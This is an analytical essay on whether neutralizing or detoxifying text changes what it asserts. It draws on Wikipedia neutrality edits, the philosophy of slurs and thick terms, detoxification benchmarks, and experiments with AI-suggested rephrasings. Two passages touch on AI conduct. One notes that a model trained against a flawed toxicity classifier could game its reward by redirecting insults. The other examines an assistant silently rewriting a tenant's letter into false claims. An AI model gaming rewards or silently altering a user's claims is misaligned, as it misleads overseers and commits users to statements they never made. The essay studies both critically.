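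Framing edits can also change what a sentence asserts. One editor changed "fantastic" to "accurate" in a description of some copies of Jean-Michel Basquiat's paintings. This introduced a new claim, because a copy can be wonderful to look at and still get the colours wrong. One-sided terms, which only one party to a dispute would choose, can also carry a claim of their own. Everyone can agree that Israeli forces "captured" the eastern half of Jerusalem, but "liberated" adds that they freed it. Another editor changed "Colombian terrorist groups" to "Colombian paramilitary groups". The new description did not follow from the old one, since a group can use terror without being organized like an army.

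The study also tested whether a program could find the word an editor had objected to in 230 sentences with a one-word edit. A program that used lists of positive and negative words found it 15% of the time, and one that used Wikipedia's own list of words to avoid found it 10% of the time. Adding factives, hedges, entailments, the surrounding words and other features raised the program's accuracy to 34%. The most popular choice among ten crowdworkers was right for 37% of the sentences. Emotive vocabulary is evidently a poor guide to what editors consider slanted. But this doesn't show that the slant is always in the claim, because the hardest words for both the program and the crowdworkers were terms loaded only within a particular topic, such as "orthodox" in a sentence about Christian theology.

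### What happens to the assertion in the Wikipedia pairs

Pryzant and colleagues print nine sample pairs from the Wiki Neutrality Corpus and label each by the kind of bias the editor removed. We can also sort the pairs by how the edit affected what the sentence asserts.

| Original | Neutralized version | Effect on the assertion |
|---|---|---|
| a new downtown "will bring back" something | "its promoters hope will bring back" | Attributed |
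| "revealing" a world conspiracy | "alleging" one | Commitment withdrawn |
| an "exposé" on nutrition studies | "statements" on them | Commitment withdrawn |
| "the deepest" game | "one of the deepest" games | Weakened |
| gameplay "pilfered from" another game | "based on" it | Weakened |
| a lead programmer "usually spends his career" in obscurity | lead programmers "often spend their careers" in it | Weakened |
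| Arab "militants" | Arab "forces" | Description changed |
| marriage as a "holy union" | a "personal union" | Description changed |
| "mankind's" idea of hell | "humanity's" | Kept |

In the downtown sentence, the original writer predicts what the development will do. The editor replaces that prediction with a statement of what the promoters hope it will do. People can hope for things they don't expect, so the edited sentence doesn't attribute a prediction to the promoters either.

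"Revealing" and "exposé" both imply that there was something to uncover. An author can allege a conspiracy that does not exist or make statements about nutrition studies that are wrong. The new sentences keep the book and its topic, but the Wikipedia article no longer implies that either author is right.

"One of the deepest games in the world" is still an opinion, and the article still presents it as a fact. In the sentence about programmers, the editor changed "usually" to "often" as well as "his" to "their". The first change altered the claim about obscurity, because something can happen often without happening in most cases. Changing only "his" would have left that claim untouched. The sentence is easy to misclassify because Pryzant and colleagues label it as demographic bias, based on "his".

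The "militants" pair reads "Jewish forces overcome Arab militants", and the bias lies in the mismatch between the two labels. An editor could have made them match by using either "militants" or "forces" for both sides. Those words describe the fighters differently, so the editor would need to know something about the fighters to choose between them. Likewise, someone who believes marriage is holy will not think "personal" is the same idea in plainer words.

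Only one of the nine edits clearly leaves the assertion unchanged. The researchers chose these pairs to illustrate types of bias, so the proportion need not hold for the whole corpus, but they evidently thought some edits that change the claim were typical of the task. Pryzant and colleagues ask only for a similar meaning, so they could accept most of this classification and reply that the main proposition usually survives. For example, the edited sentence about the new downtown still says that it is under construction and that someone wants it to bring something back. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how much of a sentence counts as its meaning. But a writer who had staked their reputation on "revealing" would be unlikely to agree that "alleging" keeps the main point.

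### Why Wikipedia's rules require changed claims

English Wikipedia's policy often requires these changes, so editors who make them aren't necessarily being careless, and better training might not prevent them. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (Johnson, Liou and colleagues, 2025) quotes the policy as requiring articles to represent significant published views "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". The paper divides this into tone, which includes avoiding biased language, and due weight, which means giving each view space according to its prominence in reliable sources. It describes due weight as just as important as tone and often much harder to assess.

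Several of the policy's rules concern what an article may assert:

- Editors must not present opinions as facts. An article should not even state that genocide is evil, though it may report who has described it so.
- The same applies to disputed factual claims. Sanger, in *On genuine neutrality versus enforced consensus*, quotes the rule as it stood around 2026: "Avoid stating seriously contested assertions as facts."
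- Editors must not present facts as opinions either. Johnson and colleagues give the example "Scientists believe that the Earth is round."

Under the third rule, heavy hedging is a breach of neutrality. The sentence about scientists is true and asserts less than "The Earth is round", but it suggests that the shape of the Earth is open to debate. A program that adds "may" or "according to critics" to every firm statement would break this rule whenever it hedged an established fact. Aiming for the middle of every dispute could also breach the policy, because Johnson and colleagues explain that it asks editors to describe a controversy without adopting a "middle ground".

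These rules supply the strongest argument for the view:

1. A sentence is biased in this way when its writer is committed to more, or to less, than reliable sources support.
2. Any rewrite that leaves the writer with the same commitment has the same mismatch with the sources.
3. So an editor who removes the mismatch must change the commitment.

The argument is sound for epistemological bias, given the policy's definition of neutrality. It doesn't apply to "magnificent" or "damn" when the word adds only warmth or anger. It also doesn't justify every weakened claim, because the weaker claim has to match the sources better than the original did. The headline in which a convicted man is merely "described as a fraudster" fails that test.

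Attribution also has to be specific. The policy warns against "weasel words", such as saying that many people think a certain baseball player is the best, because readers can't tell which people or how many. The editor should name those who hold the opinion or replace it with a fact that supports it, such as the player's batting average. By this standard, adding "Critics say" to the sentence about the ministry's cuts would be a poor edit even if the deaths were in dispute. The policy also permits some names that pass judgement, such as the Boston Massacre, when reliable sources widely use them. So a program that changes "massacre" to "incident" might make a sentence less neutral.

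Wikipedia's rules require attribution for seriously contested claims, but Wikipedians disagree about which claims those are. Sanger, who co-founded the site, accepts the rule but argues that editors state disputed positions as fact once they have declared a consensus. One of his examples is the article on the Covid-19 lab-leak theory, which states without attribution that there is no evidence of laboratory involvement. Sanger objects that the FBI and the US Department of Energy, among others, dispute this. An editor who wanted to keep the wording could appeal to the rule against presenting facts as opinions. Examining the sentence's wording would not settle their disagreement, which would be about which sources count and how much conflict between them is serious.

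The detailed rules are also not universal. Johnson and colleagues counted 126 of Wikipedia's more than 300 language editions with a neutrality policy. In June 2026, Wikipedia editors began discussing a short global standard for the smaller editions. In *A global standard for Neutral Point of View*, Risker (2026) explains that English Wikipedia's policy already contains everything in the proposal and goes considerably further. The proposed text calls for impartial articles that reflect reliable sources, but it has no rule about stating opinions as facts or facts as opinions. A developer who gave a model only this text would leave the model to determine when to change a claim.

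### Whether a slur has a neutral counterpart

Text given to detoxification programs often contains slurs, and the obvious edit is to replace each slur with the group's ordinary name. Whether this keeps the claim depends on whether the two words make sentences true in exactly the same circumstances. Philosophers often discuss the question using "Boche", an old insult for Germans that has lost most of its force.

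Williamson (2003), in *Inference, Reference and the Semantics of Pejoratives*, defends an answer that goes back to the logician Gottlob Frege, who separated a word's sense, which affects whether a sentence is true, from its tone. "Dog" and "cur" apply to the same animal, but only "cur" is insulting. On this account, "My neighbour is a Boche" is true if and only if the neighbour is German, so a program that replaces "Boche" with "German" removes only the contempt.

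Michael Dummett suggested, and Robert Brandom took up, an account on which a word's meaning consists in the inferences people make with it. For "Boche", the inferences are that a German person is a Boche and that a Boche is cruel. On this account, anyone who uses the word is reasoning from nationality to cruelty, so "German" is not an equivalent. Williamson objects that this has implausible consequences for what it takes to understand a slur, since people who would never make the second inference still understand the insult and could hardly be offended by it if they didn't.

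The strongest opposition comes from a theory that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pejorative Language* lists as "combinatorial externalism". On this theory, contempt is part of the word's meaning. To call someone a Boche is to say, roughly, that they ought to be treated badly in certain ways for having certain bad traits, all because they are German. Discriminatory institutions and their stereotypes determine which treatment and which traits, so the speaker need not have them in mind. Since nobody deserves such treatment for being German, the word applies to nobody, and "My neighbour is a Boche" is false even if the neighbour is German. In that case, a program that replaces "Boche" with "German" changes a false sentence into a true one.

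The main argument for this theory is that it explains how people can reject a slur. Someone might protest, "There are no Boches, only Germans." If the two words had the same truth conditions, the protest would contradict itself, and "Germans are Boches" would be as undeniable as "Germans are Germans". On the externalist theory, the protester is right. Williamson's side would have to say the protester is objecting to the word rather than denying a fact, which is possible but less natural.

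Negation is a problem for the theory because it doesn't remove the insult. "My neighbour is not a Boche" still insults Germans, although on this theory it is true. Hedger (2012) makes this behaviour central to his own position in *The Semantics of Racial Slurs*. He says the offensive content "scopes out" of logical operators, and concludes that slurs express contempt without describing anyone, so many sentences containing them are neither true nor false. If he is right, the program that replaces "Boche" with "German" creates a claim where there was none. This seems hard to accept, because a listener could reply to "My neighbour is a Boche" with "No, she's Austrian", and would be correcting a mistake about the neighbour. Externalists can explain the insult under negation differently, since denying that someone is a Boche suggests that other people are.

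The Fregean account seems the best guide to rewriting a sentence that only identifies somebody. "German" keeps the information that the neighbour is German, which is probably all that a decent reader would want from the original. But the protest that there are no Boches is a counterexample, because a program that replaced the slur there would produce "There are no Germans, only Germans", which is nonsense.

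### Whether "cruel" has one

Evaluative words raise a similar question, and the case for changing the claim is better here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* contrasts thin terms, such as "good" and "wrong", with thick ones, such as "cruel", "kind" and "selfish", which evaluate a person or action in a more particular way. "Reckless", in the sentence about the ministry's cuts, is also thick.

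Suppose an encyclopedia article states that prison guards were cruel to an inmate, and an editor wants to replace "cruel" with something neutral. "Harsh" is milder but still a criticism. "Caused pain to" is neutral, but it could also describe a dentist treating a patient. "Knowingly caused pain, and did not care" is closer to the original meaning, but most readers who accepted that description would still disapprove of the guards.

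On a reductive account, such words have a neutral counterpart, even if English has no convenient word for it. The philosopher R. M. Hare held that these words combine a description with an attitude of approval or disapproval. On this view, an editor could in principle keep the description of the guards' conduct and leave out the condemnation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Thick Ethical Concepts* says that many writers believe a thick concept can be favourable in one context and unfavourable in another. This would support the reductive account, because if the evaluation varies while the description stays the same, the two at least look separable.

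John McDowell argued otherwise, in what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* calls the "disentangling argument". If "cruel" were a neutral description with condemnation added, an outsider could learn the description alone and apply the word correctly to new cases without knowing why people condemn cruelty. McDowell doubted that this is always possible. Teasing, neglect and torture can all be cruel, yet they may share nothing that someone could recognize without understanding the moral concern that leads us to group them. A defender of the reductive account can reply that an outsider could learn what the insiders tend to condemn, as an anthropologist does, and predict their use of the word without sharing their attitude. This reply shows that the outsider need not disapprove of cruelty, but not that the outsider could do without the idea of disapproval, as a neutral description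 would require.

Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue that an evaluation can follow from facts. She held that behaviour is rude when it causes offence by showing a lack of respect, so someone who agrees that a remark did this cannot deny that it was rude. If she was right, an editor might replace "rude" with a description that has the same truth conditions and still not neutralize the sentence, because the judgement would follow from the description.

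An editor who wants to remove "cruel" usually replaces it with facts, as the policy recommends for opinions about baseball players. "The guards withheld water for two days" is neutral in wording and probably more damning, but it is a different claim, and the editor has to find it in a source. A program given only "The guards were cruel" doesn't have those facts, so it can keep the judgement, attribute it to somebody or replace it with something vaguer.

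### Abuse with no inoffensive version

Some messages are abusive because of what they assert. Khondaker, Abdul-Mageed and Lakshmanan (2024), in *A Framework for Detoxification with Explanations*, call a text non-detoxifiable when nobody can make it inoffensive without changing its meaning. A mild invented example is "Everyone from the next village is a thief." It has no swearword to delete, and any version the villagers would not resent has to drop the accusation against all of them. "Some people from the next village steal" is a weaker claim, and "I don't trust the next village" is about the speaker. By contrast, changing "idiot" to "person" in "Some idiot from the next village stole my bike" removes only the insult and keeps the claim about the theft.

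Some sentences can't be detoxified even though the slur in them has a neutral counterpart. If Williamson is right, replacing "Boche" with "German" in "Never trust a Boche" doesn't change who the sentence is about, but "Never trust a German" is still abusive.

Khondaker and colleagues point out that earlier researchers' training data excluded non-detoxifiable texts, which cannot be made inoffensive without changing their meaning. Khondaker's team kept such texts, paired them with inoffensive rewrites, and added a separate program to warn users when a rewrite had changed the meaning.

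Defenders of the first view can reply that these cases are a minority, and that most everyday abuse is removable wording. The paid workers who built the ParaDetox collection changed little in each sentence, and Khondaker and colleagues themselves note that its rewrites often just delete the strong words. This is good evidence that many rude messages have a harmless point, but weaker evidence about abuse in general, because the collection contains only sentences that somebody managed to clean up.

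Khondaker and colleagues' tests suggest that deleting strong words leaves a good deal of abuse behind. They ran a program trained on ParaDetox on toxic messages, mostly from websites it had not seen in training, including Facebook, YouTube and Fox News. An automatic classifier judged 68% of its rewrites non-toxic. The same kind of model trained on their own pairs reached 89%, but its rewrites were less similar to the original messages, averaging 66 on a scale where 100 means the same, compared with 82 for the ParaDetox program. Some of the toxic rewrites may contain insults that the ParaDetox program had not learned, and some of the lost similarity is harmless rewording. The second model was also trained on rewrites that deliberately changed the meaning. Even so, the program that stayed closer to the original messages left almost a third of them toxic, which is more than we would expect if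 removing a few words were enough to fix nearly all everyday abuse.

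## The view that less offence is worth some lost content

Khondaker and colleagues' results suggest that builders sometimes have to choose between leaving abuse in a message and losing some of its meaning. People who hold the third view would accept the loss. They only have to prove that softening a message is better than what would otherwise have happened to it, even if the softened version doesn't mean the same as the original.

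If an offensive post isn't rewritten, a moderator will often delete it. *Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual responses to toxic behaviour as punitive, such as removing content or banning users. If a blogger writes "The ministry's damn reckless cuts killed 40 patients last winter" and a moderator removes it for the swearing, readers learn nothing about the cuts or the deaths. If a program instead posts "The ministry's cuts contributed to the deaths of 40 patients last winter", the new version drops the charge of recklessness and weakens the causal claim, but readers still learn that 40 patients died and can ask the ministry why.

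A softened post may also reach people who would ignore the original. *Thread With Caution* (2022) surveyed users of a tool that warns them when an online discussion is becoming tense. In that survey, 29 of 47 were less willing to take part in a discussion that seemed likely to turn uncivil, and only two were more willing. Rude writers may lose readers for their other posts too. In the survey experiment in *Negative Impact of Online Political Incivility on Willingness to See Political Comments* (2024), people were less willing to see more from the writer of a fictional comment when the comment was uncivil.

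The targets of abuse have interests too. Brigham Young University cites a Pew Research Center survey in which 41% of American adults had personally experienced online harassment. If a message contains a slur, the exact wording matters to the sender, but the recipient is the one harmed by it.

### How good the comparison with deletion is

The argument from deletion works only for messages that a moderator would have deleted. If a platform would have left the blogger's post alone, the rewrite with "contributed to" replaces the full accusation, and the platform needs another justification for the loss. Rewriting takes little effort once a program can do it, so a platform might well rewrite posts that no moderator would have bothered to remove.

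Some messages are too abusive to rewrite acceptably. In *Chinese Toxic Language Mitigation via Sentiment Polarity Consistent Rewrites* (2025), annotators reviewed a language model's rewrites of 5,132 sentences. They accepted 482 unchanged, corrected 1,085, marked 709 of the original sentences as not toxic, and discarded 2,856, more than half, as excessively toxic. Kambhatla, Lease and Rajadesingan (2024), in *Promoting Constructive Deliberation*, propose that moderators offer softer versions of comments they might otherwise remove. But they left the most toxic replies out of their study because rewriting those would usually have changed the meaning significantly. Rewriting is therefore least useful as an alternative to deletion for the most toxic messages, which moderators are presumably most likely to delete.

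A rewrite can also be worse than deletion, even when it keeps most of the original words. If a blogger's post becomes "The ministry's cuts did not cause the death of any patient", the blogger appears to have defended the ministry, whereas deleting the post would have left them saying nothing.

Removing abuse has had mixed effects on readers. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues used a browser extension to hide toxic posts at random on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube for six weeks. Users who saw less toxicity wrote less toxic posts but spent less time on the sites. A survey experiment suggested that toxicity makes people curious, so some readers may pay more attention to a rude post. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, a later six-week experiment with 664 users, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) found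 that hiding toxic posts worsened users' mental health. Neither of the experiments that hid posts tested rewriting, which would also hide the abuse but leave readers with something to read.

Platforms can also try to reduce offence without changing the wording of posts, so nobody has to decide which parts of a claim are expendable. The University of Washington's *Study shows feed reordering can lower partisan hostility without removing posts* (2026) describes a tool that moved extremely hostile political posts further down X feeds. In a ten-day experiment with about 1,200 participants during the 2024 American election, people who saw fewer of these posts reported warmer feelings towards the opposing party. Kernell and Noh (2026), in *The AI Referee*, studied more than 39 million comments on a South Korean news site and found that uncivil content fell after the site introduced automated flagging.

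### Putting a price on lost meaning

Ziegenbein, Skitalinskaya and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Rewriting of Inappropriate Argumentation using Reinforcement Learning from Machine Feedback*, expressed the trade-off as a formula. They trained a model to rewrite inappropriate arguments from reviews, discussion forums and question-and-answer sites. An argument could count as inappropriate for being abusive, excessively emotional, hard to follow or closed to other opinions. Unlike most developers of earlier systems, they let the model add and delete content, since the problem might lie in the argument itself as well as its style.

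The model receives a reward for each rewrite:

> r = α × (similarity to the original) + (1 − α) × (appropriateness of the rewrite)

Two existing programs supply the scores, each from 0 to 1. One measures how similar the rewrite is to the original, and the other estimates how appropriate the rewrite is. α sets how much similarity counts.

Suppose that copying an offensive argument word for word would score 1 for similarity and 0.1 for appropriateness, while a drastic rewrite would score 0.3 and 0.9. If α, the weight on similarity, is 0.6, copying earns 0.64 and the rewrite 0.54, so the model does better by leaving the offence in place. If α is 0.4, copying earns 0.46 and the rewrite 0.66. A fairly small change in α can therefore reverse what the model learns to do.

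The researchers also subtracted a penalty for moving too far from the model they started with:

> R = r − β × log(P_trained ÷ P_start)

P_trained is the probability the trained model gives the rewrite, and P_start is the probability the untrained version gives it. If the two are equal, the penalty is zero. If training has made the rewrite twice as likely, the penalty is about 0.69 times β, where β sets how strict the penalty is. Averaged over many rewrites, this is the KL measure that MaRCo also uses. The penalty discourages the model from producing strange text that happens to get high marks from the scoring programs. It doesn't directly protect the writer's claim, because it compares the model with its earlier version, not the rewrite with the original argument.

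Ziegenbein and colleagues started with a version of Meta's LLaMA that had learned to follow instructions. They trained four versions of it with different weights, using 35,537 arguments that a classifier had labelled inappropriate. They then tested these versions, the original model and five human editors on 225 other arguments. Fifteen native English speakers judged the rewrites, with five people rating how appropriate each one was and how well it preserved the meaning. In a separate study, judges compared rewrites in pairs, and the researchers used these comparisons to calculate a ranking from 1 (best) to 6.

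| Rewriter | Weight on similarity | Classifier accepts rewrite | Appropriateness (1–5) | Meaning kept (1–5) | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, similarity favoured | 0.6 | 37.3% | 2.70 | 4.75 | 5.15 |
| Trained, equal weights | 0.5 | 82.7% | 3.15 | 3.38 | 4.01 |
| Trained, appropriateness favoured | 0.4 | 93.3% | 3.50 | 2.96 | 2.43 |
| Trained, appropriateness only | 0 | 96.0% | 3.77 | 2.65 | 1.89 |
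| Untrained model | – | 62.1% | 3.22 | 4.17 | 4.32 |
| Human editors | – | 77.3% | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3.18 |

With less weight on similarity to the original text, the rewrites became more appropriate but kept less of the meaning. The judges ranked the appropriateness-only version, which kept the least meaning, first for 44.9% of the arguments. They ranked the version that favoured similarity last for 51.6%.

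This does support the view, since the judges saw that a good deal of meaning had been lost and still liked the results. But they ranked the rewrites on overall quality and appropriateness, so the winning model was judged partly on what it had been trained to do. It also wrote the most fluent prose, scoring 4.16 out of 5 compared with 2.89 for the version that favoured similarity, so some of the preference may be for better writing. Agreement between the judges was modest. Above all, none of the judges had written the arguments, and Ziegenbein and colleagues acknowledge that a writer might judge the rewrites differently.

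The results also show that losing more meaning doesn't always make a rewrite more appropriate. The judges rated the untrained model's rewrites slightly more appropriate than those of the equal-weights version, and much better at keeping the meaning. The human editors kept about as much meaning as the equal-weights version but were clearly better at removing inappropriate content. So before accepting a loss of content for the sake of politeness, we should ask whether a better rewriter could have avoided it.

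Some losses were also much worse than others. A few judges complained that the appropriateness-only version had neutralized or reversed the argument's position, sometimes by changing a single word, such as "not" to "is", and sometimes by adding counterarguments and concluding that different points of view mattered. This happened especially with short arguments. The researchers suggest that deleting an argument may be better than rewriting it when it consists of one offensive, irrelevant sentence. They also say their program is not ready for real use.

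A classifier can also reward a change that doesn't make the text less offensive. In a test in *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), the language model Haiku labelled "Clearly, you ate lead paint chips as a child" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you". No human rater had called most of these sentences toxic. If a training reward used such labels, a model could raise its score by redirecting an insult from one person to another. The rewrite would still contain the insult but would no longer show whom the writer was addressing.

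### Whether softer wording helps people talk

*Leveraging Artificial Intelligence for Democratic Discourse* (Argyle, Bail and colleagues, 2023) tested softened wording in real conversations in October 2022. The researchers recruited 1,574 people in the United States and paired those who wanted stricter gun laws with those who did not for an online chat about the subject. In a random selection of the pairs, GPT-3 offered one person three alternative versions of their message at every other turn, before it was sent. One restated the partner's point, one acknowledged that the partner's view was legitimate, and one was simply more polite. Writers could send any of these, edit them or keep their own words, and they accepted about two-thirds of the suggestions.

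Partners of people who received at least one suggestion rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher on questions such as whether they had felt understood. They also scored 2.5 points higher on willingness to respect political opponents and let them express their views. This rose to about 6 points in conversations long enough for the planned four suggestions, though only 44% of participants had conversations that long. People who received the suggestions did not rate their conversations higher, but they became more willing to respect opponents by a similar amount.

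Participants' positions on gun policy changed no more than they did in conversations without the AI, and a follow-up nearly three months later found no lasting effects. This is only weak evidence against the view, since a brief chat was unlikely to change anyone's politics for good, but the benefit is a better conversation rather than a lasting reconciliation.

Rephrasing may have changed what the messages claimed even though participants' opinions stayed stable. Argyle and colleagues found that the rephrased messages covered the same topics in the same proportions as the originals, but a comparison of topics would not detect a change from "Background checks would stop shootings" to "Background checks might stop some shootings." The rephrasings that participants accepted contained more hedges and more expressions of agreement than the originals, so a participant could send a message that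 committed them to less than their original wording.

Kambhatla and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite Reddit replies in six ways meant to make them sound more receptive, meaning more willing to engage with an opposing view. Crowdworkers compared the rewrites with 75 originals on a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favoured the rewrite. Adding hedges and thanking the other person each scored 1.54, and emphasizing agreement scored 1.71. The researchers did not have enough data to say which strategy was best, but hedging had no obvious advantage. They also defend hedges because a weaker claim is harder to refute, but that does not help a writer who wanted to make the stronger claim.

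The other strategies also have risks. If a program adds "I agree that" to a reply, it commits the writer to something they may not believe. Kambhatla and colleagues acknowledge that the most receptive version may preserve less of the meaning than a subtler one.

### Whether the benefit requires a weaker claim

More recent experiments suggest that much of the benefit of softening posts comes from tone, whereas the view would be strongest if readers responded well because the claims were weaker. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) asked 3,303 people in Britain and the United States to write about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then argued against each person's position. The researchers randomly varied whether the counterargument was respectful, whether it used evidence or emotion, whether it signalled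 willingness to compromise, and which party its supposed author supported.

A respectful tone raised the share of high-quality replies by 9 percentage points, compared with 6 for evidence and 5 for willingness to compromise. To count as high quality, a reply had to be respectful itself, so part of the effect is that people reply more politely to polite arguments. But respectful arguments also made people more open to other views on the issue. Disrespect made readers think the argument was weaker and its author less well informed. None of these changes in wording altered people's positions on the issue.

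This supports the idea that abuse can stop readers from considering a claim fairly. It gives less support to dropping the claim to reduce offence, because the researchers varied respect separately from compromise, and respect helped by itself. Evidence and willingness to compromise also worked about as well in disrespectful arguments as in respectful ones, so rudeness had not made readers disregard the arguments entirely.

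Isley, Gaebler and colleagues (2026), in *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy*, tested rewritten comments more directly. They used a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Language models took replies that answered yes and made them more receptive without changing the verdict. Two hundred participants each compared five originals with their rewrites. They rated rewrites of human comments 1.50 points higher than the originals on a seven-point scale, and thought the poster would be more likely to listen to the rewrites. Model-written replies were already gentler, and rewriting them raised their ratings by only 0.13 points.

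Participants who agreed that the person was in the wrong liked the rewrites at least as much, so they were not simply welcoming a more lenient judgement. In a larger set of human comments, the rewrites kept the verdict 97.9% of the time. However, a rewrite can keep the verdict and still weaken a claim. Changing "You were cruel to your sister" to "I think you could have handled this better" still puts the person in the wrong, but it removes the accusation of cruelty.

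The result also depended on how the researchers asked for the change. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash judged users more leniently when simply told to be more receptive, but their judgements hardly changed when they wrote an answer first and then revised its wording. Because revising afterwards avoided most of the loss of content, this is evidence against accepting such losses too readily.

The experiment measured which replies people preferred, not whether anyone took the advice. Hruschka and Appel (2026) came closer to measuring an effect on readers, in two experiments where chatbots argued against participants' political views. Here too the chatbots kept disagreeing, but those that used receptive wording and showed they were listening left people feeling warmer towards their opponents and more willing to talk to them.

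### What changes when the edit is silent

Argyle and colleagues' results do not support changing messages without asking. Their participants rejected about a third of the suggestions, probably including many that misrepresented them, and a silent editor would send those too. People who chose a rephrasing also knew what their partner was about to read and could continue the conversation with that in mind. If a platform secretly adds "I can see you care a lot about this issue" to an angry message, the partner might reply warmly to a courtesy the writer never offered, and the writer, not knowing the reason for the warmth, may answer as angrily as before.

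The other experiments avoid this problem only because no writer had to defend a sentence that a program had changed. Participants in Isley and colleagues' study compared comments side by side, and GPT-4 wrote the arguments in Heide-Jørgensen and colleagues' study from scratch. Ziegenbein and colleagues call it ethically doubtful to change a text without the writer's agreement, and people who think that only the writer may change a claim consider this objection decisive.

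Rewriting may also mislead readers about how strongly other people feel. *Benchmark on Peer Review Toxic Detection* (2025) includes a scientific reviewer's sentence, "I find this assumption absurd", which GPT-3.5 changed to "I respectfully disagree with this assumption". An author who would know from the original that the paper is in trouble might treat the rewritten objection as a difference of opinion and leave the assumption in.

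*From Notepad AI to Social Media* (2026) reports that rewriting harmful comments often shifts their emotion from negative to neutral or even positive, and presents this as a way of reducing harm. It probably does reduce harm for people the comments insult. But a health minister who reads only the rewritten comments about hospital cuts could conclude that the public is fairly unconcerned about the cuts. The Chinese rewriting project tries to avoid this by keeping negative sentences negative. That would prevent a complaint from turning into praise, but it could still weaken the complaint, since "absurd" and "respectfully disagree" are both negative but differ in strength.

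People can also disagree more deeply while using calmer language. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) compares political comments on Reddit before and after the release of ChatGPT. The comments became less hostile, while ideological divisions appear to have deepened. The study doesn't show that rewriting caused either change, but anyone judging the argument by its tone would have thought the two sides were getting closer.

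A defender of softening can reply that abuse is a poor guide to strength of feeling, since some people swear at everything. A rewrite can also remove an insult and keep the severity. The reviewer could have written, "This assumption is so implausible that I can't accept the results", which is just as severe but doesn't ridicule the paper. A program that made this change would have to guess whether the reviewer rejected the results or only the assumption, while the reviewer could say which in a few seconds.

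## The view that only the writer may change the claim

People who hold the fourth view would have the program ask the reviewer what "absurd" was meant to cover, since only the reviewer knows. They think a rewriter may tell a writer that a claim looks too strong and suggest a weaker one, but must not make the change without being asked. They would object to a program deciding what the blogger who wrote that the ministry's cuts killed 40 patients will have to defend, even if the blogger's evidence is weak and "contributed to the deaths of" is the better phrase.

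### Who words a sentence and who answers for it

In *Forms of Talk*, the sociologist Erving Goffman (1981) divided the speaker into three roles. The animator physically produces the utterance, the author chooses the sentiments and the words that express them, and the principal is the person whose position the words establish. When a press officer reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the press officer is the animator, the speechwriter is the author and the minister is the principal. If the statement turns out to be false, journalists will want the minister to explain it.

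People can be answerable for words that somebody else is saying. In a conversation that Charles Goodwin analyses in *Interactive Footing* (2007), Ann tells a story about something her husband, Don, said. Ann says the words, but Don has to answer for them, so he depends on her to get them right.

A writing assistant that corrects a spelling mistake does a little of the author's work. One that changes "killed" to "contributed to the deaths of" does much more, because it chooses what to assert as well as how to word it. In both cases the assistant is still acting for the user, who will have to answer for the sentence.

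Goffman's roles alone don't show that anyone has done wrong. Speechwriters often write ministers' words, and few people mind, because the ministers tell them the policy and read the draft. Speakers can also distance themselves from what they are saying by indicating that somebody else chose the words or that they no longer hold the belief, according to EMCA Wiki, a reference site on the study of conversation. But writers can do this only if they know that the words have changed.

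Suppose a tenant writes this to a landlord, and asks an assistant to correct the English:

> You ignored the leak I reported on 3 March, and on 20 April the ceiling fell in.

The assistant returns:

> Thank you for looking into the leak I mentioned in March. Unfortunately, the ceiling came down on 20 April before the repair could be completed.

The new letter is polite but false. Its thanks presuppose that the landlord investigated the leak, and "completed" suggests that a repair had started, but neither happened. Because both claims are implied, a tenant checking the grammar could easily miss them. The tenant is sincere and knows what happened, but has now told the landlord in writing that a repair was under way. If they end up in court, the landlord can produce the letter, and the tenant will have to concede the point or explain that a computer wrote it. Losing the exact date may also hurt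 the tenant, because the case could depend on when the landlord learned of the leak.

Most unrequested changes will do less harm than this, but the argument doesn't depend on the harm being large. How firmly to state a claim depends on the evidence, and the writer normally has more of it than the program, which has only the sentence. The tenant, for example, knows whether a plumber came. Asking the tenant would take a few seconds, whereas an unnoticed mistake could cost as much as a ceiling. The landlord also has an interest in getting the tenant's own account, because a signed letter is useful evidence only if the signer meant what it says.

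Sometimes the program is right and the writer is wrong. If a student's essay puts a battle in the wrong year, the program may well have the right one, but a suggestion is still enough because the student can then fix the date. The same reasoning applies when a program makes a claim stronger. A chemist who writes that a compound "may slow corrosion" has probably chosen "may" with care, and will have to defend the stronger claim to other chemists if the program deletes the word.

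The view is less convincing for text that nobody signs. Wikipedia contributors know that strangers will rewrite their sentences, and readers don't treat an article as any one contributor's word. An editor who changes "revealing" to "alleging" therefore doesn't commit a particular person to a new claim, and the main question is whether the new claim matches the sources.

### The copyeditor's query

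Publishers faced this problem long before language models existed. A copyeditor corrects spelling and punctuation without asking. If a correction would change the meaning, the usual norm is to leave the sentence alone and query the author. Beside "killed 40 patients", the copyeditor might write, "Does your source show that the cuts caused the deaths? If not, perhaps 'contributed to'?"

An author who receives a query about a strong claim can accept the suggested change, or keep the claim and add a source to support it. A silent substitution gives the author no chance to add that source.

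Queries are also useful when something is obviously wrong but the fix is unclear. Suppose a manuscript reads, "The ministry denied that it had not closed the ward." The author may have written one negative too many, and deleting "not" would repair the sentence. But if the author meant the sentence as written, deleting "not" would reverse its meaning. A copyeditor or program that has only that sentence can't know which the author intended.

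Human editors don't always follow this norm. Newspaper editors on deadline often change a reporter's story without asking. But the newspaper publishes the story under its own name as well as the reporter's, and prints a correction if the story is wrong. The company that makes a writing assistant doesn't put its name on the tenant's letter. Nor can it cite lack of time as a reason not to ask, because a program can produce its queries along with its edits.

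The number of queries is a more serious difficulty. An author who receives 300 of them will stop reading them properly, so a good copyeditor saves them for changes that matter. A program could reasonably send a query only when an edit would leave the writer with something different to defend. That would include thanking the landlord but not swapping "also" for "too".

### What AI developers' rules cover

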